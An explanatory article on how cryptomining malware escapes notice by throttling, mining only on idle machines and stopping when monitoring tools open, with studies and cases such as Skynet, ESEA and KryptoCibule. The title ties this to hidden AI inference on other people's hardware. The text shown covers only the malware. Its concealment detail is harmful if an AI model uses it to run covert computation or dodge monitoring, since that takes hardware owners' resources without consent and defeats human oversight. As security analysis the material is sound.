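# How cryptomining malware hides by running slowly or only on idle machines, and what this implies for hidden AI inference

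## What does cryptomining malware take, and who might notice?

Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computer without consent. It takes only processor time and electricity, whereas ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment, so the victim always finds out. A cryptojacking program earns as long as it runs, so its operator has a reason to keep it unobtrusive. Some of these programs deliberately run below full speed, wait until the user has gone, or stop when someone opens a monitoring tool. Running an AI model secretly on other people's hardware would involve a similar trade-off between speed and concealment.

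Cryptomining malware is almost as old as Bitcoin, which dates from 2009, and it is still common. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* records attacks by mining programs on the computers of 213,003 users in that quarter, about three times as many as encountered ransomware. It also counts 6,067 new variants of mining software, almost twice as many as in the previous quarter. These figures cover only customers who share their data and only the miners that Kaspersky's products caught, so they don't measure how much mining goes undetected. The volume of attacks probably follows the price of the coins. *Digging Gold with a Spoon* (Cartagena, Grana and Go, 2025) describes a resurgence of mining malware and gives as one possible cause a 45% rise in the price of the cryptocurrency Monero, from $196 to $285, in the first months of that year.

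### Mining as guessing

A cryptocurrency records payments in a blockchain, a public ledger made of blocks, each containing a fingerprint of the one before. In Bitcoin, Monero and other currencies that rely on "proof of work", a miner's computer earns the right to add the next block by solving a puzzle. It takes the contents of the proposed block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation that produces random-looking output and that nobody knows how to reverse. If the output falls below the target set by the network's rules, the block is valid, and the miner collects new coins and transaction fees. Otherwise, the computer changes the number and tries again.

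Miners have no better method than trial and error, so a miner's chance of success is proportional to its computing power, as Tekiner, Acar and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2021), a survey of cryptojacking. Hash rate measures this power as the number of guesses a machine makes per second.

If a machine makes *h* guesses per second for *t* seconds, and each guess succeeds with a very small probability *p*, the expected number of successes is *p* × *h* × *t*. Only the product of speed and time matters, and the products for different machines add up. Ten machines at a tenth of their speed earn on average as much as one at full speed, and a machine that works six hours a day earns a quarter of what it would earn around the clock.

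Each guess is also independent of the others. A miner that has failed a billion times is no closer to success than one that has just started, so if it stops without warning, it loses only a small fraction of a second's work and can resume an hour later. Few other kinds of heavy computing are so easy to interrupt. Each machine can also search its own range of numbers without exchanging data with the others, so a thief can spread the work over thousands of computers with slow or unreliable connections.

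Only the first miner to find a valid block gets the reward, and a single home computer might wait years to find one. Miners therefore join pools, which combine many participants' guesses and divide any reward in proportion to hash rate, as Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) describe in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*. To measure each participant's contribution, the pool accepts outputs that meet an easier target as evidence of work done. Participants receive smaller but more regular payments, and even a slow machine that works at odd hours earns a share.

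### Why a stolen machine pays

An ordinary miner pays for hardware and electricity, and stays in business only if the coins are worth more than the two combined. Suppose an old desktop uses 50 cents of electricity a day to produce 10 cents' worth of coins. Its owner would lose 40 cents a day by mining, but a cryptojacker using the same machine would gain 10 cents, because the owner pays for the electricity.

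The thief's costs come from getting the program onto the machine, as the software itself is cheap. In the underground forums that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil studied, a Monero miner disguised to evade antivirus programs cost $35 on average, and one online service built customised miners for $13. They write that a criminal with hundreds of hijacked machines can match the hash rate of a medium-sized mining farm.

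Mining slowly also costs less when the hardware is free. A mining farm that ran its machines at half speed would still owe rent while underusing equipment it had paid for. A cryptojacker has no money invested in the machine, so running slowly costs only the coins that it does not mine.

### Which coins, on which chips

Even with free electricity, some coins are not worth mining on an ordinary computer. People first mined Bitcoin on central processors (CPUs), then on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel, and then on ASICs, chips built for a single task, in this case computing one hash function. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) points out, with Bitcoin as its example, that such chips make mining on ordinary processors uneconomical. As the total hash rate grows, the network makes the mining puzzle harder, and a laptop's share of the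 reward shrinks to almost nothing.

Monero, which appeared in 2014, was instead designed to let people with ordinary computers mine it. Its developers chose hash functions that need a good deal of memory as well as calculation, and changed them from time to time so that a chip built for one version would be useless for the next. In 2019 they adopted RandomX, which makes each guess depend on things that a general-purpose processor does well. Its core is a simulated processor, according to the specification in Debian's *RandomX* source files, so a chip that was good at RandomX would have to be much like a CPU. This design also made it profitable to mine on other people's ordinary computers without their permission. Monero also hides who pays whom, which makes the proceeds harder to trace.

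The change of target shows up in malware collections. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil extracted the payment addresses from tens of thousands of mining programs and sorted the programs by the year each first appeared. They found 223 that mined Bitcoin and 281 that mined Monero in 2014, and about 3,800 and 31,000 in 2017. The Bitcoin addresses had earned less than $5,000 in the pools the researchers could query. Tekiner and colleagues found that 7,111 of 20,200 samples had an antivirus label containing "bitcoin", which seems to conflict with this. But a label is much weaker evidence than a payment address because, as they concede, it depends on the antivirus company having named the right currency.

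Ethereum's proof-of-work puzzle suited graphics cards (GPUs), and until 2022 Ethereum was by far the largest reason to mine with them. On 15 September 2022 it switched to "proof of stake", in which participants lock up coins to win the right to propose blocks. Mining no longer produces valid blocks, according to the network's own account, *The Merge*. Within a day, the chief mining officer of the company Bitfarms declared GPU mining dead, as DatacenterDynamics reported in *Ethereum merge shifts cryptocurrency to proof of stake*.

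He judged too quickly. In *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) used the speeds of twelve graphics cards to convert other coins' hash rates into their Ethereum equivalents. They found that at the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's former capacity had moved to other coins. More than five months later, at least 12% was still mining them, although the reward for the same computation had settled at about an eighth of its former level.

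A fall of that size can turn a profit into a loss for anyone who pays for power, but a thief still earns an eighth of the old income. Malware that mines on GPUs has survived. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports a case from November 2026. Ethereum's departure removed the most profitable use of a stolen graphics card, and mining Monero on CPUs remains the usual choice.

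### Miners in web pages and installed miners

A miner can run on a victim's processor either as a script in a web page, which the browser executes when it loads the page, or as a program installed on the machine. Some researchers, including Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, use "cryptojacking" only for the scripts, while Tekiner and colleagues use it for both.

Web-page cryptomining boomed after a service called Coinhive began offering a ready-made script in 2017. Its makers meant it as an alternative source of income for website owners, but attackers soon planted it in other people's sites and in advertisements. Such a script needs no installation, but it can use only the CPU and normally stops when the visitor leaves the page. Attackers therefore liked video sites, where people stay for a long time. Coinhive closed in March 2019, after a sharp fall in Monero's price made it unprofitable.

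An installed miner has to get past more defences. It may arrive inside a pirated or imitation program, by tricking the user, or through a security flaw. Once installed, it can restart whenever the machine does, use the GPU, and detect things a web page cannot, such as which other programs are open. Many attackers use XMRig, a legitimate open-source Monero miner, instead of writing their own, and set it to pay into their account.

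Installed miners also run on servers, both in companies' own buildings and in the cloud, where processors are powerful and stay on all night. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes a botnet (a group of hijacked machines under common control) that had mostly hit machines with AI tools such as Ollama, which runs language models on the owner's hardware. Phones are poorer targets because mining drains their batteries and can make them overheat or crash. Tekiner and colleagues found web scripts that checked for mobile devices and did not mine on them.

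### What gives a miner away

A program that computes around the clock leaves traces in several places, and different people are in a position to see them.

| Sign | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Programs respond slowly or stutter | The person using the machine; on a server, its customers |
| Fan noise and heat | Anyone in the room; in a data centre, staff who watch temperatures |
| A battery that runs down quickly | The owner of a laptop or phone |
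| A higher electricity bill | Whoever pays it, often weeks later |
| A higher cloud bill | The account holder or the finance department |
| Records of CPU and GPU use | An administrator, or software that watches for anomalies |
| Connections to a mining pool | Whoever monitors the network |
| Alerts about suspicious programs or commands | The user or a security team |
| Many machines paid through one account | The operator of the pool |

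Most of the physical signs are ambiguous. A laptop may be slow and hot because it has too many browser tabs open or dust in the fan. Detection software can be misled too, because games and graphics programs also keep a processor busy. Tekiner and colleagues warn that a detector that relies on processor use alone will raise many false alarms. Timing helps, because high CPU or GPU activity is most suspicious on a machine that should be idle, as Pappy, Nguyen and colleagues note in *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes.

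Bills are also ambiguous, and their usefulness depends on who receives them. A household's electricity bill gives one total for the refrigerator, heating and computer. A company that rents cloud servers gets an itemised bill and may have set a spending limit, but if its servers are always on at a fixed price, a miner can keep them busy without changing the bill.

Several known miners were discovered by means other than a victim noticing a slow computer. According to Tekiner and colleagues, a security company noticed irregular traffic from an Italian bank's internal network to a known botnet and traced it to a Bitcoin miner. Another miner was found on US Department of Defense servers during a contest in which outsiders looked for security flaws; it had collected 35.4 Monero by then. Ram (2026), in *From Registry-Stored PowerShell to In-Memory Cryptocurrency Mining*, investigated repeated alerts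 about commands running on a Windows machine and found a miner. Cases like these reach the literature because somebody was monitoring, so they don't show how many home users notice a noisy fan and reinstall Windows. They do show that a miner can be detected by how it arrives and what it contacts, whatever its speed.

The pool operator sees the thief's account but never the victim's machine. More than about a hundred machines under one account suggests a botnet, and some operators ban such accounts. In September 2018 Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the accounts of one large campaign to the biggest pools. Two of those accounts had connected from 5,352 and 8,099 different internet addresses. Both had been banned a month later, and the campaign moved to another pool.

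Of these observers, malware authors have put much of their effort into evading the machine's user. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil describe a shift towards techniques for hiding from the user, as distinct from antivirus software. Malware authors use three behaviours that sacrifice some of the hash rate in the hope of keeping the miner on the machine for longer. With throttling, the miner deliberately uses only part of the processor's capacity. With idle-time mining, it runs only, or mainly, when no one is using the machine. With pause on inspection, it stops when a monitoring tool opens or an administrator logs in.

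## How does a miner limit its use of the processor, and what does the limit cost?

A miner that takes all the processing power it can get slows down everything else on the machine. *Truth in Web Mining* (Papadopoulos, Ilia and Markatos, 2018) measured this effect on a four-core desktop computer by running a calculation, which stood in for the user's work, while web pages containing miners were open. With a typical mining page open, the calculation ran at only 43% to 54% of its normal speed, depending on how many cores it used. The processor and network adapter together drew 68 watts, compared with 32 watts for pages with advertisements, and the cores reached 73–77 °C instead of 43–50 °C. In 39% of cases, the miner took all of the processor's capacity and the calculation lost two thirds of its speed.

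A miner that uses only part of the processor causes less of this disturbance but makes fewer guesses. Published reports usually give the limit as a single percentage, such as "50% of the CPU", but the same percentage can describe quite different ways of limiting the miner.

### Pauses, threads, priority and GPU caps

The most direct way to slow a miner down is to make it pause between guesses. The pauses last a fraction of a second, so if every core mines for 30% of the time, a monitoring tool that averages over a second or more shows about 30% use. Other programs can run during the pauses, and the chip produces less heat. The hash rate falls roughly in proportion to the time spent mining.

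A miner can also run fewer threads. A thread is a stream of work that the operating system assigns to a core, and a miner normally starts one for each core it uses. On a simple four-core processor, two mining threads keep two cores fully busy and leave two free, so overall processor use shows as 50%. Someone writing a letter probably won't notice, because a word processor rarely needs more than one core, but someone editing video will, because that software uses all of them. The hash rate falls, but often by less than the drop in displayed processor use suggests.

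A miner can also run at low priority, which sets no ceiling on its processor use. It runs on every core, but the operating system serves other programs first, so the miner gets only the processor time they leave unused. On a machine that is idle for most of the day, this reduces mining very little. The user's programs stay fairly quick, although they still compete with the miner for memory. Low priority doesn't reduce electricity use or heat. The processor shows up as fully busy, the fan runs, and a laptop's battery drains as quickly as it would if the miner ran at normal priority.

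A miner that uses the graphics card has to limit that too, because the same chip draws the screen. At full speed, mining can make windows and video stutter, and because a powerful card uses more electricity than most CPUs, its fans can become the loudest thing in the room. The miner can pause between batches of guesses, or it can lower the card's power or clock speed. A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, so the last few percent of speed produce a disproportionate amount of heat, and a moderate cap can quieten the fans while losing few coins. The operator of Skynet, a botnet active around 2012, reportedly capped graphics cards at about 60%. Mining on the graphics card barely changes the reported CPU use, because the work is counted as GPU use.

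### Coinhive's throttle

Coinhive's script let website owners choose the number of threads and the throttle, which was the share of time each thread spent resting. At a throttle of 0.8, each thread worked about 20% of the time. If one guess takes *w* seconds and the throttle is *T*, the pause after it must last *w* × *T* / (1 − *T*) seconds. A browser miner in 2018 needed about 50 milliseconds per guess on an ordinary core, so it would pause for 50 milliseconds at a throttle of 0.5, 200 at 0.8, and 450 at 0.9.

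A miner's total processor use is the share of available threads it runs multiplied by the share of time each thread works. One script that Tekiner and colleagues reproduce used four threads with a throttle of 0.8, which means each thread worked a fifth of the time. On a processor that can run eight threads at once, that uses a tenth of the capacity.

Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues (2018) report in *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* that the script timed each guess and adjusted the next pause accordingly, which only roughly approximated the chosen throttle level. They built 24 test pages with miners from Coinhive and a competitor, CryptoLoot, at throttles from 0 to 0.99. Processor use never dropped below 20%, however high they set the throttle, and their detection software recognised all 24 miners. They attribute the 20% floor to a rule in the script that limited each pause to two seconds.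 That rule does prevent use as low as 1%, but with guesses as short as 50 milliseconds it would still allow use well under 20%, so something else in the script or the browser must have kept the processor busy.

Throttling was also optional. Coinhive's default throttle was 0, so the miner used the visitor's whole processor unless the website owner changed the setting. The company's example used 0.3. Three groups of researchers have tried to find out which settings people chose, and their results differ a good deal.

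Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues (2018), in *A first look at browser-based cryptojacking*, write that most of the scripts discovered were set to use around 25% of the CPU, which they consider low enough that users won't notice. They also mention reports of 100% use in the first days after Coinhive's launch. They don't give a count or explain how they arrived at the 25%.

Musch and colleagues visited the million most popular websites, found 1,939 that began mining as soon as the page opened, and measured each one's processor use for 30 seconds. The most common level of use was between 50% and 70%. About 5% of the sites tried to use more cores than the browser reported, which gains nothing once every core is busy.

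Tekiner and colleagues searched the source code of 6,269 web pages with mining scripts and found a throttle of 0.9, meant to limit a script to 10% of the processor, in 1,384 of them (22%). They counted only that exact setting, so the figure leaves out scripts with other throttles, such as 0.8 or 0.5. It also includes scripts that no longer worked. If the floor that Musch and colleagues found applied to these scripts too, their actual use was closer to 20% than to the intended 10%.

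The measurements by Musch and colleagues are the best evidence of the three for how hard web miners worked in the spring of 2018, and they suggest that the miners limited their processor use moderately at most. This makes sense because visitors to the sites in their study stayed about three minutes on average. The owner of such a page had to avoid annoying people into closing it, but had no long-term presence on their machines to protect. A throttle also doesn't prove an intention to hide. Tekiner and colleagues point out that legitimate site owners who mined instead of showing advertisements also throttled their miners, to give visitors a better experience.

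### Caps on servers, and one that failed

Installed miners can stay for months, so their operators gain more from being discreet. In June 2018 Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, which trains security specialists, wrote that the latest miners he had seen were "less greedy". *New and Improved Cryptominers* (Ullrich, 2018) analyzes a sample that had entered a server through a flaw in Struts, a widely used toolkit for web applications. The miner shut down older copies of itself and some competing miners, counted the machine's processors, and started half as many mining threads as there were processors.

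The same sample also checked whether the processor had built-in instructions for AES, an encryption method that was then part of Monero's hash function. If it did, the sample downloaded a version of the miner that used them, which let each thread make more guesses per second. Because this offset some of the output lost by running fewer threads, the operator may have earned only slightly less than with an older, cruder miner.

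The Register's *How polite* reported Ullrich's observation as a general change among malware writers. Optiv's *Intelligence bulletin when cryptomining attacks* describes another miner that started threads on only half of the available cores. Other operators carried on as before. A later post by the SANS Internet Storm Center examines a script that carried a long and growing list of other programs' names and changed the server's memory settings to improve performance. The post concludes that the battle for processor time continues. Two or three samples show that halving the threads was a known practice in these years, but not how common it was.

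A CPU limit in a miner's configuration file does not always take effect. KingMiner, a Monero miner that first appeared in June 2018, broke into Windows servers by guessing their passwords. Its configuration limited it to 75% of the CPU, but it used 100%, according to *KingMiner*, an analysis for the security company Check Point (Solomon and Ikan, 2018).

Solomon and Ikan don't explain the failure, but there are several possible causes. KingMiner ran a cut-down copy of XMRig, and XMRig's documentation page *Maximum CPU usage* calls the percentage setting the program's most confusing option. The setting is only a hint that the miner uses to decide how many threads to start, so it can change processor use only in steps. A four-core machine allows 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, a two-core machine allows 50% or 100%, and on a single core the setting does nothing. It also does nothing if the miner has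 already saved a configuration. The number of cores or a saved configuration could have cancelled KingMiner's limit, and so could a mistake by whoever cut the program down. An analyst who finds "75%" in a configuration file therefore knows what limit the operator wanted, but has to run the miner to find out how much of the processor it uses.

### What the cap costs in guesses

A miner's income depends on its load, the share of the machine's full mining capacity that it uses, averaged over time. Measurements show that the load can differ greatly from the processor usage the machine displays, so a reading of 25% doesn't necessarily mean that the miner earns a quarter of what it could.

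In *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018), Saad, Khormali and Mohaisen put a Coinhive script on a test page and opened the page on two laptops and a phone, all running on battery. They tried throttles of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, starting each run with a full battery and recording its level every 30 seconds. The table gives the guesses per second and the charge left at the end of each run.

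| Device and length of test | Charge left without mining | Throttle 0.1 | Throttle 0.5 | Throttle 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows laptop, 85 minutes | 82% | 21 per second, 10% left | 14 per second, 19% left | 5 per second, 57% left |
| Linux laptop, 71 minutes | 70% | 26 per second, 3% left | 16 per second, 22% left | 5 per second, 54% left |
| Android phone, 163 minutes | 76% | 5 per second, 11% left | 3 per second, 32% left | 2 per second, 49% left |

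Raising the throttle from 0.1 to 0.9 should cut the working time from 90% to 10%, a factor of nine, but the laptops' hash rate fell only by a factor of four or five. The most likely reason is that the throttle did not reduce processor use as far as its setting specified. Musch and colleagues found that real use could not drop below 20%. If that was also true here, the working time fell from 90% to 20%, a factor of 4.5, which fits both laptops well.

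This explanation fits the middle setting less well. At a throttle of 0.5, the laptops should have made 56% as many guesses as at 0.1, but they made 67% and 62%. A processor that is idle half the time stays cooler and can run faster while it works, which may account for the difference. But Saad and colleagues used one device of each kind and gave the hash rates in whole numbers, so the difference could also be noise.

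In Saad and colleagues' battery tests, mining on the Windows laptop at a throttle of 0.1 used 72 percentage points of charge beyond what the machine would have used anyway. At 0.5 it still used 63, even though the miner made a third fewer guesses. Battery drain fell roughly linearly with throttle only on the phone, although Saad and colleagues describe the relation as linear. On the Windows laptop, raising the throttle from 0.1 to 0.5 saved 9 points of charge, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 saved 38. Moderate throttling probably saved so little because a processor that wakes up many times a second has little chance to enter its low-power states. A laptop owner who goes by the battery would therefore notice a miner at 0.5 nearly as easily as one at 0.1.

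### Why the last threads add little

Limiting a miner's threads can slow mining much less than one might expect. Musch and colleagues ran the Coinhive miner on several processors, first on one core and then on the whole chip. The next table shows their results for four Intel processors and the number of threads each can run at once.

| Processor | Threads | Cache | Guesses per second, one core | Guesses per second, whole chip | One core's share |
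|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon E5-1650 v3 (workstation) | 12 | 15 MB | 22.2 | 148.9 | 15% |
| i7-7700K (desktop) | 8 | 8 MB | 21.4 | 115.3 | 19% |
| i7-6820HQ (laptop) | 8 | 8 MB | 23.2 | 90.2 | 26% |
| i7-5557U (laptop) | 4 | 4 MB | 21.1 | 35.5 | 59% |

Each core in these chips can run two threads at once by sharing its circuits between them, which Intel calls hyper-threading. The operating system shows the two threads as separate processors, but together they do much less than twice the work of one. The "one core" figures must come from a single thread, because the i7-7700K has only four cores but made more than five times as many guesses with all of them as with "one core".

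The i7-5557U has two cores and runs four threads. The operating system counts each thread as a processor, so it shows a miner with one thread as using about 25% of the machine. That miner makes 21.1 guesses per second out of a possible 35.5, which is a load of 0.59. The operator therefore loses 41% of the income, although three quarters of the machine appears to be unused. The other three threads would add 14.4 guesses per second between them, fewer than five each.

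One cause is the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor. CryptoNight, the hash function that Monero used until 2019, repeatedly reads from and writes to a 2 MB work area for every guess. This is fast if the area fits in the cache, but otherwise the thread has to wait for the computer's main memory, which is much slower. The i7-5557U's cache has room for two such areas, so a third and a fourth thread push the others' data out.

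The cache can't be the whole explanation, though. All four processors have about 1 MB of it per thread, yet they gain very different amounts from running all their threads. With eight threads, the desktop chip did 5.4 times as much work as with one, and the i7-6820HQ only 3.9 times as much. The two laptop chips gained the least, probably because limits on power and heat force a laptop processor to run at a lower clock speed when all its cores are busy than when it runs a single thread.

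Figures from Musch and colleagues set bounds on how fast these chips would mine with half their threads running, the cap that Ullrich saw, although they did not measure that case. Six threads on the Xeon, one per core, could make at most six times 22.2, or 133 guesses per second, which is 89% of the whole chip's output. They would make at least half of the chip's output, provided that each additional thread adds no more than the ones before. So a cap that shows up as 50% on the display would cost between 11% and 50% of the income on the Xeon, and between 26% and 50% on the i7-7700K. On the two laptop chips, half the threads might have mined as fast as all of them. Ullrich noted that the script he examined ignored hyper-threading when it counted processors. On a server with that feature, "half the processors" means one thread per core, which uses most of the mining capacity.

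All these figures come from CryptoNight running in a browser, which is slower than an installed miner. CryptoNight's successor, RandomX, still depends heavily on the cache. It needs 2 MB of cache per thread, according to *RandomX and RAM* (2026), a help page from the mining company Kryptex, so a processor with 16 threads and 16 MB of cache would do best with about eight mining threads. An installed miner that runs eight threads on such a machine shows up as 50% processor use and loses little or no income. If it pauses those threads half the time, it shows up as 25% and loses about half its income.

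## How does a miner decide that a machine is idle?

A miner that is always throttled earns less than it could, even when nobody is using the machine. Its operator can avoid much of that loss by running it at full speed while the user is away and slowing or stopping it when the user returns, but the miner then has to detect whether the user is away. Researchers worked on this problem long before cryptocurrency existed, because they wanted to use their colleagues' computers at night without annoying them.

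### Borrowing idle computers with permission

Around 1980, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had more than 100 Altos, early personal computers joined by a network. Many stood unused for long periods, especially at night. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe a "worm", a single computation that ran on several Altos at once and looked for a replacement whenever it lost one. They also imagined what a fellow researcher called "vampire programs", which would take over hundreds of machines at night and retreat to one or two in the morning.

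The worm found idle machines by querying them over the network. Cox (2008) explains in *Worms and Distributed Computations* that an Alto could hold only one program at a time, so people usually closed theirs before going home. An unused Alto then ran a memory test program, which replied to queries from other machines that the Alto was idle. The worm could not forcibly interrupt a running program, and users could take their machines back at any time by restarting them. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software a worm would have needed to write to a disk, so that people could safely leave their disks in the drive.

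A program that runs only at night can still be noticed in the morning if it crashes machines, as one of these worms did. Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight and found dozens of crashed machines the next day. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that it crashed every Alto it reached and the worm then searched for another. They stopped it with an emergency signal they had prepared in advance, but by then 100 machines around the building had crashed.

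*Condor* (Litzkow, Livny and Mutka, 1988) presented a scheduler from the University of Wisconsin that found idle workstations, ran other people's jobs on them, and moved a job elsewhere when the owner came back. These workstations could run many programs at once, so Condor had to infer whether anyone was using them. *Condor Technical Summary* (Bricker, Litzkow and Livny) gives an example of a rule from 1991, under which a workstation counted as idle only if nobody had touched the keyboard for 15 minutes and the "load average", the number of programs running or waiting for the processor, was no higher than 0.3.

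When the owner returned, Condor suspended the job but kept it on the machine for about five minutes, because owners often came back for only a few seconds, for example to check their mail. If the machine stayed busy, Condor removed the job and later resumed it on another machine from its last saved state. It saved that state at regular intervals rather than when the owner returned, because saving then kept the disk busy while the owner wanted to use it. A miner needs none of these steps because it has no progress to save.

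Condor also let each workstation's owner decide what counts as idle, as jbasney (1998) writes in *Condor 6.0*, the announcement of a later version. With a hidden miner, the thief makes that decision instead of the owner.

SETI@home, which began in 1999, brought the same idea to home computers. Volunteers let their computers search radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life. The writer Sean McManus says the program ran as a screensaver on Windows and Macintosh computers and as a low-priority task on Unix machines. A screensaver starts when nobody has used the keyboard or mouse for a set time, so SETI@home could use the operating system's existing test for idleness. The screensaver was also visible to anyone who walked past.

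### Three meanings of "idle"

"Idle" can mean that nobody has touched the keyboard or mouse for a while, that the processor has little to do, or that nobody is logged in. All three are often true in the middle of the night, but they can differ. Someone watching a film may not touch the keyboard or mouse for an hour while still using the machine, and a long calculation left to run overnight keeps the processor busy when nobody is there.

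| Test | Someone is watching a film | A calculation runs overnight while its owner is at home |
|---|---|---|
| No recent input | Idle | Idle |
| Low processor load | Often idle on a recent PC | Busy |
| Nobody logged in | Busy | Busy if the owner stayed logged in, otherwise idle |

A person watching a film may not touch the mouse for two hours. A miner that checks only for input will start a few minutes into the film, when the user is watching the screen in a quiet room and can easily notice a stutter or a noisy fan. Measuring processor load often doesn't help, because recent PCs decode video with special circuits in the graphics chip, which leaves the processor little to do. Checking whether anyone is logged in would keep the miner off during the film, but many people stay logged in at home while they sleep, so a miner that relied on this test would hardly ever run.

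During the overnight calculation, nobody is there to hear the fan, but the miner and the calculation compete for the processor. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a calculation ran at about half its normal speed beside a typical web miner. At that rate, an eight-hour job would take about sixteen hours, and its owner would find it half done the next morning. Checking processor load prevents the miner from treating such a machine as idle, provided that it excludes its own load. Otherwise it would classify the machine as busy as soon as it started mining.

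The input test doesn't work on a server because nobody sits at its keyboard. The server would appear idle all day, even while thousands of customers used it over the network. A miner on a server can instead check the load or the time of day, or it can limit itself permanently, as the sample Ullrich analysed did by using half the processors. The best-documented cases of idle-time mining all come from personal computers.

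### Skynet and the two-minute rule

Rapid7's *Skynet, a Tor-powered botnet straight from Reddit* (2012) analyses malware that spread through pirated downloads on Usenet, an old discussion network also used for file sharing. The malware mined Bitcoin, stole passwords and could flood websites with traffic. Its creator had answered questions about his work on Reddit more than six months earlier, under a throwaway name. He said his botnet had about 10,000 computers, while Rapid7 estimated 12,000 to 15,000.

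Skynet monitored every key press and mouse movement. It began mining after two minutes without input and stopped immediately when input resumed. The operator could also request a status report from any infected machine, which included its idle time and hash rate.

On Reddit the operator explained that he stopped the miner when the user came back "so it doesn't suck your fps at MW3", meaning the frame rate in the shooting game Modern Warfare 3. He had also given the miner low priority so that films would play smoothly, and he held the graphics cards at around 60% to keep them from overheating and their fans from racing. He seems to have known that a two-minute rule would treat a person watching a film as absent, and the low priority and the 60% cap made that mistake less noticeable. The cap probably helped more, since priority governs access to the main processor and most of the work was on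 the graphics card.

Rapid7 confirmed the two-minute rule by reverse engineering the malware. The only evidence for the low priority and the 60% cap is an anonymous criminal's boast.

The botnet apparently escaped public notice for half a year after the Reddit thread, although the thread was widely covered. The idle rule may have helped, but Skynet had other protection. Only 7 of 42 antivirus programs recognised the sample, and it communicated through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from and where it goes. Rapid7's researchers found it by accident in a download, so we can't tell from this case whether any victim had noticed a hot graphics card.

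### ESEA and the gamers' graphics cards

E-Sports Entertainment, known as ESEA, ran servers for competitive video games. Subscribers paid $6.95 a month and had to install anti-cheat software that gave the company full administrative access to their computers. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint* of November 2013 alleges that the company, its co-founder Eric Thunberg and its developer Sean Hunczak used this software to mine bitcoins on subscribers' graphics cards from 12 to 30 April 2013.

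According to the complaint, the code mined only when users were away from their computers. It detected their absence by monitoring the movement or position of the mouse, "among other methods" that the complaint doesn't specify. The company's anti-cheat software already tracked the mouse, so Hunczak had a ready source of information about when each player was away. He also had access to thousands of machines with powerful graphics cards.

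Help Net Security's *E-sports to pay $1M to settle covert Bitcoin mining complaint* puts the number of affected computers at about 14,000. ESEA had to pay $325,000 of the $1 million, and the state suspended the rest on condition that the company kept to the terms for ten years. ESEA and Thunberg denied the allegations, and the judgment they agreed to includes no admission that they broke the law. PCGamesN reported that Thunberg had first suggested the code was an April Fools' prank gone wrong and later blamed an employee the company had dismissed.

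ESEA's miner lasted only a few weeks. A subscriber discovered it, and the company apparently stopped using it in May. Skynet's operator used a similar rule and lasted much longer, so the rule alone doesn't determine how long a miner survives. The complaint doesn't explain how the subscriber found the code, but players who pay for a fast graphics card have more reason than most people to watch its temperature and fan speed. They would be puzzled to find the card hot after an hour of idleness.

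Gamers and other owners of powerful graphics cards are still attractive targets. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign that distributed miners under the names of well-known utilities, including HWMonitor, which displays a computer's temperatures, and FurMark, which tests graphics cards under heavy load. Microsoft's analysts think the attackers cared more about the mining value of each machine than about the number of machines. But people looking for a temperature monitor probably intend to use it, so these victims were also unusually likely to notice a miner.

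### KryptoCibule adds the battery

ESET's *KryptoCibule* (2020) describes malware that had spread through pirated software and games since December 2018, mostly in Czechia and Slovakia. It ran XMRig on the CPU and a second miner on the separate graphics card, if there was one. It repeatedly checked the battery level and the time since the last input, and adjusted how hard it mined based on both.

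| Condition | Graphics card | CPU |
|---|---|---|
| No input for 3 minutes and battery at 30% or more | No limit | No limit |
| More recent input, or battery between 10% and 30% | Paused | One thread |
| Battery below 10% | Stopped | Stopped |

When the user returned, Skynet stopped completely, but KryptoCibule kept one CPU thread going, which would cause little disturbance on most computers. KryptoCibule quit if it found certain monitoring tools running.

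KryptoCibule's battery rule only partly hides one of the clearest signs of mining on a laptop, a fast-draining battery. In tests by Saad and colleagues, a lightly throttled web miner drained a Windows laptop's battery from full to 10% in 85 minutes. At that rate, the battery would fall to 30% in a little over an hour, and the rule would allow unlimited mining all that time if nobody touched the laptop. Someone who left it unplugged over a long lunch would find most of the charge gone, though the rule makes it less likely that the laptop would be dead.

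KryptoCibule waits three minutes and Skynet waits two, much less than the 15 minutes in Condor's example. Condor had to send a job across the network before it could use a machine, so it made sense to wait until the owner was likely to stay away for some time. A miner can start and stop in a moment. A short wait gives it more mining time, but it also means the miner more often starts while the user is still in the room.

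To see what the rule costs in lost mining, suppose that a desktop PC with an eight-thread processor is plugged in and switched on for 12 hours a day. Its owner uses it for 4 of those hours and leaves it unused for the other 8. KryptoCibule's CPU miner would run at full speed for 8 hours and on one thread in eight for 4 hours:

8 + 4 × 1/8 = 8.5 hours of full-speed CPU mining, out of a possible 12.

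The miner on the graphics card would run for 8 hours out of 12. Averaged over 24 hours, including when the PC is off, the load is about 35% for the CPU and 33% for the graphics card. If the operator had held the card at 60%, as Skynet reportedly did, it would do the equivalent of 4.8 hours of full-speed mining, assuming the hash rate fell in proportion.

The example leaves out several things:

- The miner has to wait three minutes at the start of each absence. Five absences a day would cost a quarter of an hour on the graphics card and slightly less on the CPU.
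- One thread in eight often does more than an eighth of the work. At the 19% and 26% that Musch and colleagues measured on two eight-thread chips, the CPU total would be 8.8 or 9.0 hours.
- People who are using a PC sometimes go without touching it. If the owner spends two of the four hours watching films, the rule counts nearly all of that time as idle, and the graphics card mines for about 10 hours.
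- The user's own programs take processor time from the miner, and the PC may go to sleep.

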